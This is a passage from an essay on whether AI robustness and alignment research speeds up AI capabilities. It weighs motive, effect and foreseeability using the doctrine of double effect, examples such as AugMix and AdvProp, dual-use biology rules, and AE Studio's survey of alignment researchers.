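The doctrine of double effect permits a harm only if it is not the means to the good end. If faster AI progress is a harm, AugMix seems to meet this condition, because its gain in clean accuracy did not help networks resist fog or blur. Scaling up GPT-3 to give safety researchers a stronger model to study does not meet it, because the extra capability was the means. The doctrine therefore separates two kinds of safety work that a test of motive alone would treat alike.

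The doctrine of double effect still requires measuring effects, since nobody can tell whether the good justifies the bad without estimating both. Some philosophers also reject the role it gives to intention. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions usually matter for how we judge the person, and much less for whether the act was permissible. On that view, a robustness team's good intentions are a reason to think well of its members, but not to fund the project.

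Rules on dangerous biological research rely heavily on foreseeability. The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could also be used to cause harm, covers experiments on listed germs and toxins. Scientists must judge whether they can reasonably anticipate certain results, such as making a germ spread more easily, and keep checking as the work goes on. Wanting to develop a vaccine doesn't exempt them. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace that policy. Its definition of dangerous research covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" results such as easier spread, so either the aim or the effect can be enough.

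These rules would be hard to copy for robustness research. Biologists have lists of dangerous organisms and results, but nobody has an agreed list of robustness experiments likely to raise accuracy. The stakes are also lower, since an experiment with a dangerous germ could start an epidemic, while an augmentation method that might add half a percentage point to ImageNet accuracy would hardly justify a formal review.

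Foreseeability also changes with the evidence. In 2018 a researcher could reasonably have expected adversarial training to lower accuracy on ImageNet. After AdvProp came out, a researcher training a very large network should have considered a gain a serious possibility. A strict judge could say the gain was foreseeable all along, because the small improvement on handwritten digits in 2014 was a hint that someone might eventually use adversarial training to improve accuracy.

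A forecast of spillover should count techniques that lower accuracy as zero rather than as losses, because people who want accuracy can ignore them. If one robustness project in 100 produces a technique that raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points, the expected spillover is 0.8/100 = 0.008 points per project, before deducting what others would have found. The expected spillover is small in this example, but it can't be negative, however many techniques lower accuracy.

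The motivated reasoning that Hendrycks warned about can also bias forecasts, so a forecast made by an outsider before the work starts would be more credible than the team's own.

Government statisticians have a practical reason to classify research by purpose, because officials setting budgets know a project's purpose long before they know its results. The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, the international guide to research statistics, separates basic from applied research partly by whether the work is aimed at a particular use. It also recommends sorting government research budgets by purpose. If an agriculture ministry pays for research on fuel cells to power remote forests, the money counts towards agriculture and forestry, although the research is about energy. By the same logic, a grant to protect networks that recognize stop signs belongs under safety even if the work consists of data augmentation.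 But the manual classifies spending, so it offers no guidance on who is responsible for a side effect.

### Four cases

The criteria agree about some kinds of research and disagree about others.

| Case | Example | Judged by motivation | Judged by effect | Judged by foreseeable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness aim, accuracy rises | AugMix on ResNet-50 | Safety research with a side effect | Capability gain as well as a safety gain | The gain counts against the project if the team had reason to expect it |
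| Robustness aim, accuracy falls | Early adversarial training on ImageNet | Safety research | Safety gain with no capability gain | Little or nothing counts against it, unless a later gain was likely |
| Accuracy aim, robustness rises | Noisy Student | Capabilities research | Capability gain as well as a safety gain | The capability gain counts in full, because the team was seeking it |
| Mixed aims | Mixup | No clear answer | Measure both changes | Any expected gain counts, whichever aim came first |

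Early adversarial training counts as safety research with little or no spillover under all three criteria. This classification covers most adversarial robustness work in vision, and much of the disagreement is therefore about a small number of techniques.

AugMix and Noisy Student both raised clean accuracy and made networks more robust to difficult or corrupted images, so they belong together if we classify work by its effect. If we classify by motivation, only AugMix counts as robustness research. The teams' motives are irrelevant to how capable and robust today's networks are, but they matter when we ask whether funding for safety speeds up AI. We can't treat Noisy Student as evidence on that question, because safety funders had no part in its aims.

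Effect alone can't distinguish spillover from any other accuracy gain. Spillover implies that a gain crossed from one kind of research into another, and we need to know the purpose of the research to tell where the gain started.

### Using motive for the source and effect for the size

One compromise is to use motive to identify where a spillover came from and effect to measure its size. Effect has to mean the improvement over the best alternative, or the compromise would exaggerate the spillover. For example, AugMix came from an effort to make networks robust, so its accuracy gain is a candidate for spillover, but its counterfactual contribution was close to zero for anyone who already had AutoAugment.

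AdvProp is a harder case because its inventors wanted to improve accuracy, using attacks that came from robustness research. If only the inventors' motive counts, AdvProp involved no spillover from safety research. But the worry is that robustness research speeds up AI, so the relevant motive is the one behind the work that AdvProp depended on. On that reading, AdvProp's advantage over the alternatives of its time counts as spillover, whether or not its inventors cared about safety.

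The same approach helps with mixed motives. We can ask whether mixup's inventors would have developed it if they had cared only about generalization, without deciding whether they cared more about that or about attacks. If so, the robustness motive added nothing to the accuracy gain, however sincere it was. Between-class learning suggests that a concern with attacks wasn't necessary.

This version of the compromise seems right, but it requires researching the history of every technique. That research is practical for the few techniques that raised accuracy and became widely used. For the rest, it is enough to record that they lowered accuracy or that nobody adopted them.

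A funder choosing projects has to forecast their effects, and the team's aims and record are useful evidence. Someone assessing past projects can use their actual effects. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing a 0.8-point gain that nobody else would have found that year. Its expected spillover is 0.08 point-years when the funder approves it, and its actual spillover is 0.8 point-years if the gain appears. A history of the field should use the higher figure, but it doesn't mean the funder made a mistake.

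Results across many projects can show whether the forecasts were reliable. If a funder approves 20 independent projects and estimates that each has a 10% chance of raising accuracy, it should expect about two gains. If six projects produce gains, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because six or more gains would occur only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were right. A funder who looked only at motives would miss this error, but one who looked only at results might punish a team for bad luck and discourage other teams from measuring clean accuracy at all.

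### What alignment researchers say

Many alignment researchers seem willing to accept some spillover. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them and described the survey in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a later post about the results, about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

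The respondents greatly overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work. Researchers who misjudge their colleagues in this way might avoid projects that most of the field would accept, or play down accuracy gains in their papers.

The question didn't distinguish between levels of risk, or between intended and unintended gains. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of a tiny gain and someone who would accept a 50% chance of a large one would both disagree with the statement. Over 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they can't have thought faster progress was harmless. AE Studio suggests they think capabilities research is already so fast that alignment work adds little to it. That would match Christiano's low estimate of acceleration, but the survey didn't test this explanation.

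The sample also has limits. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents had to have grant funding for alignment work. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The sample probably included few robustness researchers who publish at machine learning conferences and don't think of themselves as part of the alignment community.

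AE Studio, which has an interest in the answer, argues on its website that alignment methods will last only if they also make models more capable, because developers will otherwise remove them as they improve their systems. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes a similar argument. An alignment tax is what developers give up to make an AI system safe, and a negative tax would mean that the safe system also performed better. The post gives RLHF as an early example, since companies with little interest in safety adopted it to stay competitive.

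If this strategy works, companies adopt the safety method because of the capability gain, so under the doctrine of double effect the gain is a means rather than a side effect. Supporters would answer that the gain isn't bad in the first place, because companies will build more capable AI anyway and might as well do it with safer methods.

One commenter pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean several things. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a safe and very powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A method could then improve both scores in the tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend and still leave developers with a reason to build the dangerous system. The post's authors agreed that AI could become more useful on average without the safe system becoming easier to build than the dangerous one, and said they hoped for methods powerful enough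 to make the safe system the easier one.
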